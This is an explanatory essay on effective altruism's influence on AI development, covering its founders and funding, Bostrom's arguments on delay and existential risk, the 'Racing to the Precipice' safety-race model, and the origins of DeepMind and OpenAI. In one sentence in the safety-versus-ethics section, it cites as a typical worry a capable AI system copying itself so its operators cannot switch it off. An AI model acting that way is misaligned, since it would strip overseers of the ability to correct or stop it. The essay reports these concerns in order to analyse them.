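# Effective altruism's influence on AI development and its critics' objections

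## Effective altruism, transformative AI and the dispute over speed

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. It took its name in 2011 and grew out of charity for the world's poor. Early members compared charities by how many lives each saved per dollar. Many members later came to think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mattered more than any other problem, because it might end human life or radically improve it. Members have since funded AI companies, worked in them, and pressed governments to restrain them.

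Some critics say that effective altruism speeds up AI development and then gains wealth and influence from the results. Others, including Trump administration officials, say that it holds AI back. Both complaints are part of the politics of speed, meaning the struggle over how fast companies build AI and the arguments, interests and institutions that affect the pace.

### Founders and main bodies

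In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace the movement to that pledge. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer had made the moral argument for such giving in 1972. He argued that a child's distance from a possible rescuer makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries owe as much to a starving stranger abroad as to a neighbour.

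A sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, gives career advice and is named after the rough number of working hours in a career. In 2011 the two groups decided to share an umbrella body and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre runs conferences, supports hundreds of local groups and moderates the online forum where members do much of their debating, but it does not direct the movement, which has no leader.

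Most of the large-scale funding came from America. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, formed a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The partnership led to Open Philanthropy, which became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that by then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion to causes including malaria vaccines, farm animals and housing policy, and had funded work on AI safety since 2015.

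Its staff choose causes by three criteria: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much additional money would help). Neglectedness partly explains how AI joined bed nets on a list of charitable causes, since a problem can score well because almost nobody funds it.

### Size and causes

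Effective altruism has no membership list, so its size can only be estimated. Moss (2020), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, estimated that the movement had about 2,315 highly engaged members and about 6,500 active members, with a plausible range of 4,700 to 10,000 for active members. *Is effective altruism growing?* later estimated 7,400 active and 2,600 committed members. That estimate was made before Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, lost his cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022.

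In the newest figures, published in *CEA is growing again*, Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) counted people who used the Centre's own programmes in 2025. About 58,000 had at least looked into the movement, which required viewing only three pages of its website. About 10,000 took part repeatedly, 4,900 were starting to act substantially on its principles, and 2,700 recent participants held jobs that the Centre rates as high-impact. By either of the last two counts, the core is a few thousand people. Each of the four figures had risen by 20 to 25% in a year, after two years of moderate decline.

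Just over 2,000 effective altruists answered the movement's 2024 survey. Nolan and Forlini, citing the survey, report that 69% of respondents were men, 75% were white and 70% were on the political left, with an average age of 32. Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the whole movement, and less engaged people are probably less likely to answer.

Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found AI risks level with global health and poverty as the leading causes in the same survey; 35% of respondents made AI a top priority and 30% made global health one. Animal welfare and pandemic prevention came close behind. When asked to divide the movement's resources, highly engaged respondents gave 39% to causes concerned with the long-term future and global catastrophe and 30% to helping people in the near term, while less engaged respondents gave 30% and 46%.

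Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that global health and development had for many years received much more funding than AI (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

### From bed nets to AI

The reasoning that led members to AI starts from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A donor might have to choose between saving 100 lives for certain and backing a project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million. The project's expected value is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 lives, ten times that of the certain option. A donor who goes by expected value alone would back the project, although it will almost certainly save nobody. Not every member goes that far. Respondents to the 2024 survey were fairly comfortable with long shots, but on average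 they neither agreed nor disagreed that one should be roughly neutral about risk even if that might mean achieving nothing.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A laboratory-made plague that killed everyone would be one example. A permanent world dictatorship would also qualify, even if it killed no one.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most of the people who could ever live would live there. A longtermist with one grant to make might choose research against a plague that could cause human extinction over malaria nets, even if the nets were certain to save more people alive today. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 8,000 lives in expectation. If, say, ten trillion people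 who might live later also count, the same project is worth about ten million. This argument depends on whether anyone can know a number like "one in a million".

Longtermism divides the movement. In the survey, members' answers clustered into two camps, one agreeing and the other disagreeing that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. People can worry about AI without being longtermists, since someone who expects disaster within ten years can fear for people already alive. But respondents who agreed with the longtermist statement tended to rate AI risks higher.

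These arguments use two terms for advanced AI. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by running laboratories on its own and fitting a century of medical research into a decade. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a single system that matches humans at most intellectual work, such as drafting contracts, repairing software and planning experiments as well as professionals do. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, so it and AGI might not arrive together. For example, a system that could only design new materials could transform industry without being AGI.

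Timelines are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, though people often give them as dates for AGI instead. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) called it plausible that frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable models, would develop AGI within the next decade. The version that 80,000 Hours posted on the movement's forum gave 2030, about five years away. People who expect AGI in 2030 will want to fund quite different things today from people who expect it in 2070.

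### AI safety and AI ethics

Press accounts usually sort researchers who study the dangers of AI into two communities, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety focuses on loss of control and catastrophe. A typical worry is that a capable system will copy itself to other computers so that its operators cannot switch it off. AI ethics focuses on present harms such as bias, surveillance and exploited labour. A typical case is a hiring program that marks down women because it learned from a firm's past decisions. Effective altruists who work on AI mostly belong to AI safety, and some of effective altruism's sharpest critics come from AI ethics.

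*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) calls the picture of AI safety and AI ethics researchers as two hostile camps a caricature, but does find a serious disagreement between them. Safety researchers generally think that developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers give this a negligible probability for the foreseeable future. The two groups agree on much else, including that technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously and that strong government rules are necessary. Many people fit neither description. For example, the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch takes both short-term and long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention that AGI receives.

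### Six links

The reinforcement claim, made by critics, is that effective altruism speeds up AI progress and that fast progress in turn strengthens effective altruism. Different critics stress different parts of it, and some parts could be true while others are false. The claim has six links, three of which concern the movement's effect on the speed of AI progress.

1. Money and staff. The movement supplies AI companies with both. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, in 2017, as Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, recounts, and many members went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
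2. A reason to build first. If somebody is going to build dangerous AI anyway, the argument goes, careful people had better get there before careless ones. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of AI Safety*, accused the movement of creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.
3. Warnings that advertise. A company that says its product might end civilisation is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may attend mainly to the power. Bristow and colleagues list the question of whether AI companies profit from talk of existential risk among the field's basic disagreements.

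The other three run back, from speed to the movement.

4. Forecasts that look right. Members took powerful AI seriously when few others did, and each advance makes them look farsighted. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the movement's New York conference in October 2026, told AFP that its turn to AI had at first been "a little bit off-putting" and that this reaction had been totally wrong.
5. Recruits. As AI improves, more people look for a way to work on its dangers, and the movement has conferences, courses and career advisers ready for them.
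6. Donors. Some members and sympathisers own shares in AI companies, and the shares gain value as the technology advances. Émile Torres, a philosopher and longstanding critic, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its sale of shares to the public to bring the movement many billions of dollars; so Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*.

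Claims that effective altruism changed the speed of AI development all depend on a counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given action. If other donors would have given OpenAI the same sum in the same year, the 2017 grant did not speed anything up. Claims that faster AI development brought the movement recruits need a similar check, because better publicity can also bring recruits. Li and colleagues credit their growth in 2025 largely to strategic focus and outreach, including moving a conference to New York and sending more emails.

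Even if all six links hold, they form a loop only if the money and recruits that the movement gains go back into speeding up AI. If the movement grew rich on AI but spent the proceeds on restraining it, the loop would break.

### The rival charge

Other critics make the opposite accusation, that effective altruism slows AI development. They argue that donors with ties to the movement fund research institutes and advocacy groups that alarm the public and politicians, and that the resulting regulation makes American companies lose ground to China. A version of this argument was popularized by effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible and took its name in mockery of effective altruism. The Trump administration took up the attack in 2026, and David Sacks, an adviser to the president, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

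In late October 2026, the Stanford Review, a student publication, printed Wang's investigation *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), which alleged a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Three weeks later, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI.

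The two charges are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. A movement of several thousand people with no leader can fund an AI laboratory in one decade and a campaign against laboratories in the next. Some members may be speeding up AI this year while others try to stop it. But the two charges cannot both be right about the movement's net effect.

### Who counts as a member

Estimating that effect requires a rule for deciding whose actions count as the movement's, and the most influential people are the hardest to classify. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the standard example. Torres counts him among the very first effective altruists. AFP reports that he is reputed to have been a key figure in the movement's early days and now wants to keep his distance. Scribner writes that neither he nor Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has ever identified as an effective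 altruist, but also cites *Time* magazine's finding of deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders. Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of effective altruism, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei.

Avoiding the effective altruist label has become common. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving announced its new name without using the phrase "effective altruism", although its former chief of staff was chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the *CEA press kit*. This is probably partly a change of mind and partly prudence. The name lost much of its appeal when Bankman-Fried was convicted of fraud, and it became a political liability in 2026.

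Many effective altruists, even some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone, according to Abi Olvera (2026) in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*. Olvera, a former diplomat who attended the movement's 2017 conference in California, complains that outsiders judge it by its loudest minority.

Counting only people who call themselves effective altruists leaves out most of the executives and some of the largest donors, which makes the movement seem to have had little to do with the AI industry. If the definition includes anyone who has absorbed the movement's ideas, half of the field's safety researchers might belong, and critics can attribute almost any decision in the industry to effective altruism. Some leading members favour this wider definition because they think conduct matters more than labels.

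It is safer to ask about a person's specific ties to the movement: whether they took its money, worked for one of its organisations, cited its arguments as a reason for acting, or called themselves an effective altruist. Amodei's connection looks different under each. The same tests have to apply to both credit and blame. Coefficient Giving takes credit for having "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety through the researchers it supported. If the movement gets credit for what those researchers later achieved, it also bears responsibility for whatever they did to make AI more capable.

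## 2000 to 2014: early arguments about AI risk and the pace of technology

The main arguments about how fast to build AI are older than effective altruism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom did much to shape them. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher in the United States, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both came out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of human intelligence. Crary (2026) writes in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* that both were on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. They hoped for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every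 field, and later came to fear it.

### The cost of a second's delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost if advanced technology arrives late. He assumed that an advanced civilisation would settle other star systems. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds roughly 10¹³ stars. On one estimate, a civilisation with molecular nanotechnology could get 10⁴² computing operations a second from each star. Simulating one human mind takes perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the supercluster could run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once. If each life lasts about a century, 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for every century of delay, or about 10²⁹ for every second.

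Bostrom also gave a lower figure for readers who doubt that people could live inside a computer. If an average star could support ten billion biological humans, each second of delay would still mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. Both figures assume that those lives would be worth living, and that a life counts equally no matter when it takes place or how many other people exist.

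Bostrom considered and rejected the conclusion that, on these numbers, hardly anything a philanthropist could do would match bringing technology forward by even a moment. He argued that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should instead make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", because extinction would destroy the whole future and delay only a small part of it. If the settled future would last a billion years, cutting the chance of losing it by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or ten million years of delay. The delays that people can actually cause last years or decades.

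By the same calculation, a ten-year pause is worth having if it lowers existential risk by more than one in a hundred million, since ten years is one hundred-millionth of a billion years.

### Haste or caution

The vast number of future lives at stake makes the question of whether to slow AI seem more urgent, but the answer depends on whether delay reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds from other dangers. Suppose that other dangers, such as engineered plagues, carry a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and that a well-behaved superintelligence would remove them. Waiting ten years then adds about one percentage point of risk. If ten years of safety research would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 8%, waiting raises the overall chance of survival from 90% to about 91%. If the research would cut it only to 9.5%, waiting slightly lowers the chance of survival.

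In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom had already leaned towards an early arrival, writing that "getting superintelligence early is desirable" because it would help against other dangers. He also counted a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster. By that definition, a permanent ban on AI could not be safe, though a long delay might be.

Effective altruists later faced the same uncertainty. In *Differential technological development*, on GiveWell's blog, Beckstead (2015) reported that in a simple model, speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce the total risk of human extinction. But different values for a few inputs that nobody could estimate well would reverse the result.

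Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone concerned mainly with people who already exist should put more weight on developing technology quickly, because those people will die of old age unless it arrives in time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he put average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, or about 1,400 years if superintelligence brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, people alive today gain life expectancy whenever *x* is below 97%, because (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is then more than 40.

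When Bostrom assumed that safety research would lower the risk over time, the best delay was still usually a few years at most. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead*, called this accelerationism and found it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom warned, when introducing the forum version of his own paper, that it left out important factors, including existential risk to future generations. That omission matters because his 2003 case for caution rested on those generations.

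The cautious reading became the dominant one in the movement's own writing. In 2007, before the movement had a name, Peter, who writes the *Bayesian Investor Blog*, took *Astronomical Waste* as advice to spend charitable money mainly on preventing extinction. According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, people who cite the phrase in support of longtermism typically mean the loss if humanity never expands into space, rather than the loss from expanding late.

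Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues in *Effective Altruism* (2023) that Bostrom's warnings protected a programme of building AI from criticism. By conceding that AI is dangerous, she says, he made "safe AI" the goal and left no room to ask whether anyone should build it. She is right that he wanted it built. But he also wrote in 2003 that when speed and safety conflict, a utilitarian who counts all future lives should always choose safety, and a company that followed that advice would sometimes have to stop building.

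### Choosing the order of inventions

Bostrom thought bans on dangerous technologies would often fail. If a technology is profitable and needs neither rare materials nor large factories, somebody will probably develop it, and a single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating weapon could be fatal. But governments and funders can influence the order in which technologies arrive, so in *Existential Risks* he proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. A government following this principle would pay for vaccines and antiviral drugs and try to hold back biological weapons.

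AI is hard to place in this scheme. Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting", despite its dangers. He reasoned that it should come before nanotechnology because it could help people design defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen (2024) observes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that the principle has recently attracted particular interest in connection with superintelligence itself. People now commonly apply it within AI by trying to speed up research on controlling AI systems relative to research that makes them more capable.

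Someone has to decide which technologies are dangerous and who can be trusted with them. Bostrom wrote that an advance that helps attackers and defenders equally is still welcome if it comes from countries "we identify as responsible", because it increases their lead over possible enemies. Gleiberman objects that effective altruists assume that their own values are right and that they know the right order in which to develop technologies. Her objection is strongest when an invention helps both attackers and defenders, because anyone who considers a particular laboratory responsible can use Bostrom's principle to justify helping it move faster.

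### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how much safety competing teams would give up to build a powerful AI first. The Future of Humanity Institute published the paper, and Carl Shulman worked on it while a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper*.

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

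Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *µ*, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the entire gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams, but it gains only a tenth of that gap when *µ* is 10.

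For example, two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1 both begin with complete safety, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 1 to it, so it gains 0.01. It also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains 0.005 overall by reducing safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

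Both teams keep cutting precautions until *s* reaches 0.5. A win is then worth only 0.5, because half of all wins end in disaster, so the gain and loss from another small cut are both 0.005. Neither team can do better by changing course alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Each team still wins half the time, as it would have with full precautions, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

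When nobody knows anyone's capability, the general result is *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if that value is 1 or more. The table shows some cases calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of skill (*µ*) | What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | nothing | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | nothing | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | nothing | 80% |
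| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | its own capability | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | every team's capability | 42% |

Extra teams usually raise the danger, because each team is less likely to win and so bears less of the risk created by its own cuts to safety. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can raise it. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut safety, and when everyone's capability is public, the leader does so if the runner-up is close behind. Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to that condition, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. If so, progress would make the race more dangerous because teams would learn how capable they and their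 rivals were.

More competitors usually make disaster more likely, but they can make it less likely when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. In general, Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. They were less sure about secrecy, which can reduce risk-taking but also makes trust harder to build.

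This complicates the case for careful people joining the race. In the table, adding a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%. The newcomer would reduce the risk only if its arrival lowered enmity among all three teams from 1 to below two-thirds. However, every team in the model has the same preferences, so the model cannot represent a newcomer that cares more about safety than its rivals do, or one whose safety methods the others copy. It also gives a chance of disaster but no date, so it cannot show that a race makes AI arrive sooner.

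### The Singularity Institute and DeepMind

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to speed up AI development, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. The singularity is the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and technological progress becomes explosive. He then began to worry that a superintelligent system could endanger humanity, and the institute focused on that danger after moving to Silicon Valley in 2005.

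From 2006 the Singularity Institute held the Singularity Summit, a conference with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. People who feared advanced AI met people there who wanted to build or fund it. One attendee, Demis Hassabis, was looking for money to start an AI company. According to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, he met Thiel at the conference and secured his backing.

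Hassabis had prepared for a year to meet Thiel, according to Business Insider. Knowing that Thiel loved chess, he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, and Thiel agreed to meet him and his DeepMind co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day. DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 and was, by Crary's account, the first company explicitly dedicated to building AGI. In December 2010 Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, paid $2.3 million for nearly half of it, Blockworks reports.

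Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who later helped set up two institutes concerned with existential risk, also invested in DeepMind, though his part is easy to exaggerate. He explained in a reply to the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he had missed the first round and that his fund joined two later ones, ending with about 1% of the company. The investing blog post *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026) also lists Elon Musk as an early investor.

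The Summit probably helped DeepMind get started. Few investors wanted to back a research project with no product, and Hassabis sold nearly half the company for $2.3 million, which suggests he had few better offers. But he had set out to reach Thiel and might have found another way to him. The introduction also doesn't show that fear of AI persuaded Thiel to invest, because in the surviving anecdote he was won over by chess. Hassabis now worries about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

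Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, took the warnings to a much larger audience. He argued that a superintelligence would probably be catastrophic by default, because its makers would struggle to control it or give it suitable goals. He also examined ways of avoiding that outcome. MIRI started an online reading group for the book that September. Crary notes that Bill Gates said he would "highly recommend" it and that Musk and Sam Altman were similarly enthusiastic. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015.

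### The dispute over origins

Effective altruists usually trace their movement to Singer's 1972 argument about distant poverty and to Giving What We Can. Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, replies that this account leaves out the movement's roots in AI circles, and that longtermism came before effective altruism. Gleiberman goes further, calling effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and arguing that its focus on global poverty was a way to advance an agenda its leaders already held.

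Several documents from the 2000s support Crary. In 2002, seven years before Giving What We Can was founded, the Singularity Institute asked donors, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Gleiberman quotes the appeal, which uses the reasoning that effective altruists later applied to bed nets. In 2006 Toby Ord, who later co-founded Giving What We Can, published a paper with Bostrom on bias towards the status quo. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in a 2007 blog post, four years before the movement adopted it, and by 2009 Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs.

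These documents show that the founders knew the AI circle and shared some of its ways of thinking, but not that they cared about poverty only as a way to bring people round to AI. Crary herself accepts that effective altruism was not oriented towards AI at the start. For many years global health received far more of the movement's money than AI did, which would have been an expensive way to win support for AI work. Some important figures also took a long time to persuade. In early 2015, readers discussing *Superintelligence* still cited Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, as their example of someone who thought people should not act on detailed, abstract arguments about the far future.

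In the acknowledgements to *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom thanked both Brian Atkins, who funded the Singularity Institute, for comments and Peter Singer, a philosopher who wrote about poverty, for discussions. Not all transhumanists saw Bostrom's programme as their own. A 2015 article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which transhumanists had founded, called his idea of existential risk "un-transhumanist in spirit" because he treated risk as a threat to prevent instead of an opportunity.

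The evidence best fits two groups, effective altruists and rationalists, that overlapped from early on and grew closer. The usual founding story leaves one of them out. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) includes both by treating effective altruism as one part of a larger "EA formation" that grew out of the rationalist blogs of 2006 and 2007 and now includes parts of the AI industry. This definition makes it easy to attribute DeepMind's first funding to the movement. On a narrower definition, the credit or blame belongs to the Singularity Institute, since Hassabis met Thiel through its conference and not through Giving What We Can, which was then about a year old.

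## 2015 to 2021: how the movement's money and people reached the AI companies

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI began as an attempt to compete with it. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

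The email came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he accused Altman of turning to moneymaking behind his back. A jury in Oakland, California, rejected his claims on 18 May 2026. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jurors found he had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. The emails are good evidence of what the founders told each other, but the verdict does not settle whether they kept their promises.

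In June 2015 Altman proposed five people to govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. By November Moskovitz was no longer on the list, and Altman planned a board of himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, with two outsiders to be added later. The published emails from 2015 do not mention effective altruism or any gift from its donors.

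Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in commitments for OpenAI because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook. He offered to cover whatever nobody else provided. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he actually contributed $38 million in the first years. Lashinsky's *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* (2015) names Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, as another backer.

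People close to the movement influenced OpenAI's founders more through their ideas than through their money. Musk and Altman both admired Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and feared that one company would control a superintelligent system. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In another email that month, which OpenAI (2024) later published, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. In September 2017 Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal was partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create one, but added that Musk's own demands for control could make him a dictator too.

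### The $30 million grant

The movement's money reached OpenAI in March 2017. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) announced a grant of $30 million, at $10 million a year. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, lists the same grant. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, and Open Philanthropy received no shares. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

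OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this broader proposal. Open Philanthropy knew that most of OpenAI's work was "advancing the state of the art in technical AI research". It wrote that the partnership was the main reason for the grant and that what the money would pay for was secondary. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, led the field technically and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It hoped to use such a partnership to make safety work more respectable, create jobs for safety researchers and learn how the field worked.

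The sum for OpenAI was unusually large. In the same month, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) announced $1,995,425 for Bostrom's institute, about a fifteenth as much. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years for Yudkowsky's, an eighth as much. The funder explained the difference partly by expected value, since it was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

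None of the reasons it gave addressed the possibility that the money would make AI arrive sooner. OpenAI's plans give an idea of what $10 million a year could buy. In July 2017, Sutskever wanted to go from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. In an email that OpenAI published, he estimated that this would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. One year of the grant would have covered more than half of the total.

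The grant was still small compared with what competitors were spending. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 had been around $250 million, not counting computing power. OpenAI also had help from Microsoft, which in September 2016 offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. These documents don't show which experiments OpenAI would have dropped without the grant, and members' later estimates of its effect on speed differ widely.

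Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also said that it had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two leading organisations, but it did not say whether Amodei and Christiano were among those it asked. These ties are a reason to doubt that the decision was independent, but they do not establish that friendship was the motive, since a funder that wanted to understand a small field would probably have known the same people.

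The board seat's effect is harder to judge. In September 2017, when OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit company, Shivon Zilis, their go-between with Musk, said Altman had told her that Karnofsky "was irked by the move to for-profit" and had perhaps offered a larger sum if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. OpenAI remained a nonprofit that autumn, but Musk had also demanded this and threatened to stop his funding, so Karnofsky's objection may have made no difference.

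In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Karnofsky was on the board at the time, according to a draft of the announcement that Altman sent to Musk.

### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI warned in its April 2018 Charter that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

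Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had recommended merging teams for the same reason, since a team with nobody to outrun can take every precaution.

Under the clause, though, OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is close enough to success, and the Charter names no outside body to check its decision. After years of trying to win, OpenAI would have to conclude that a competitor deserved to win instead. Until then, the Charter encourages OpenAI to compete, because it also states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" and that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

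Brockman's emails from the same winter fit both a sincere and a strategic reading of the promise. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." In the same message he called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and listed what the organization had to do to keep it, including more work on safety.

OpenAI continued to cite the promise for years, and its *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents it as part of a structure that gives the company the right incentives. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) does not include it, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That may go too far, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website after Altman's text appeared. Altman also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other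 AGI developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further", though he does not commit to helping a rival finish first.

### The departure that produced Anthropic

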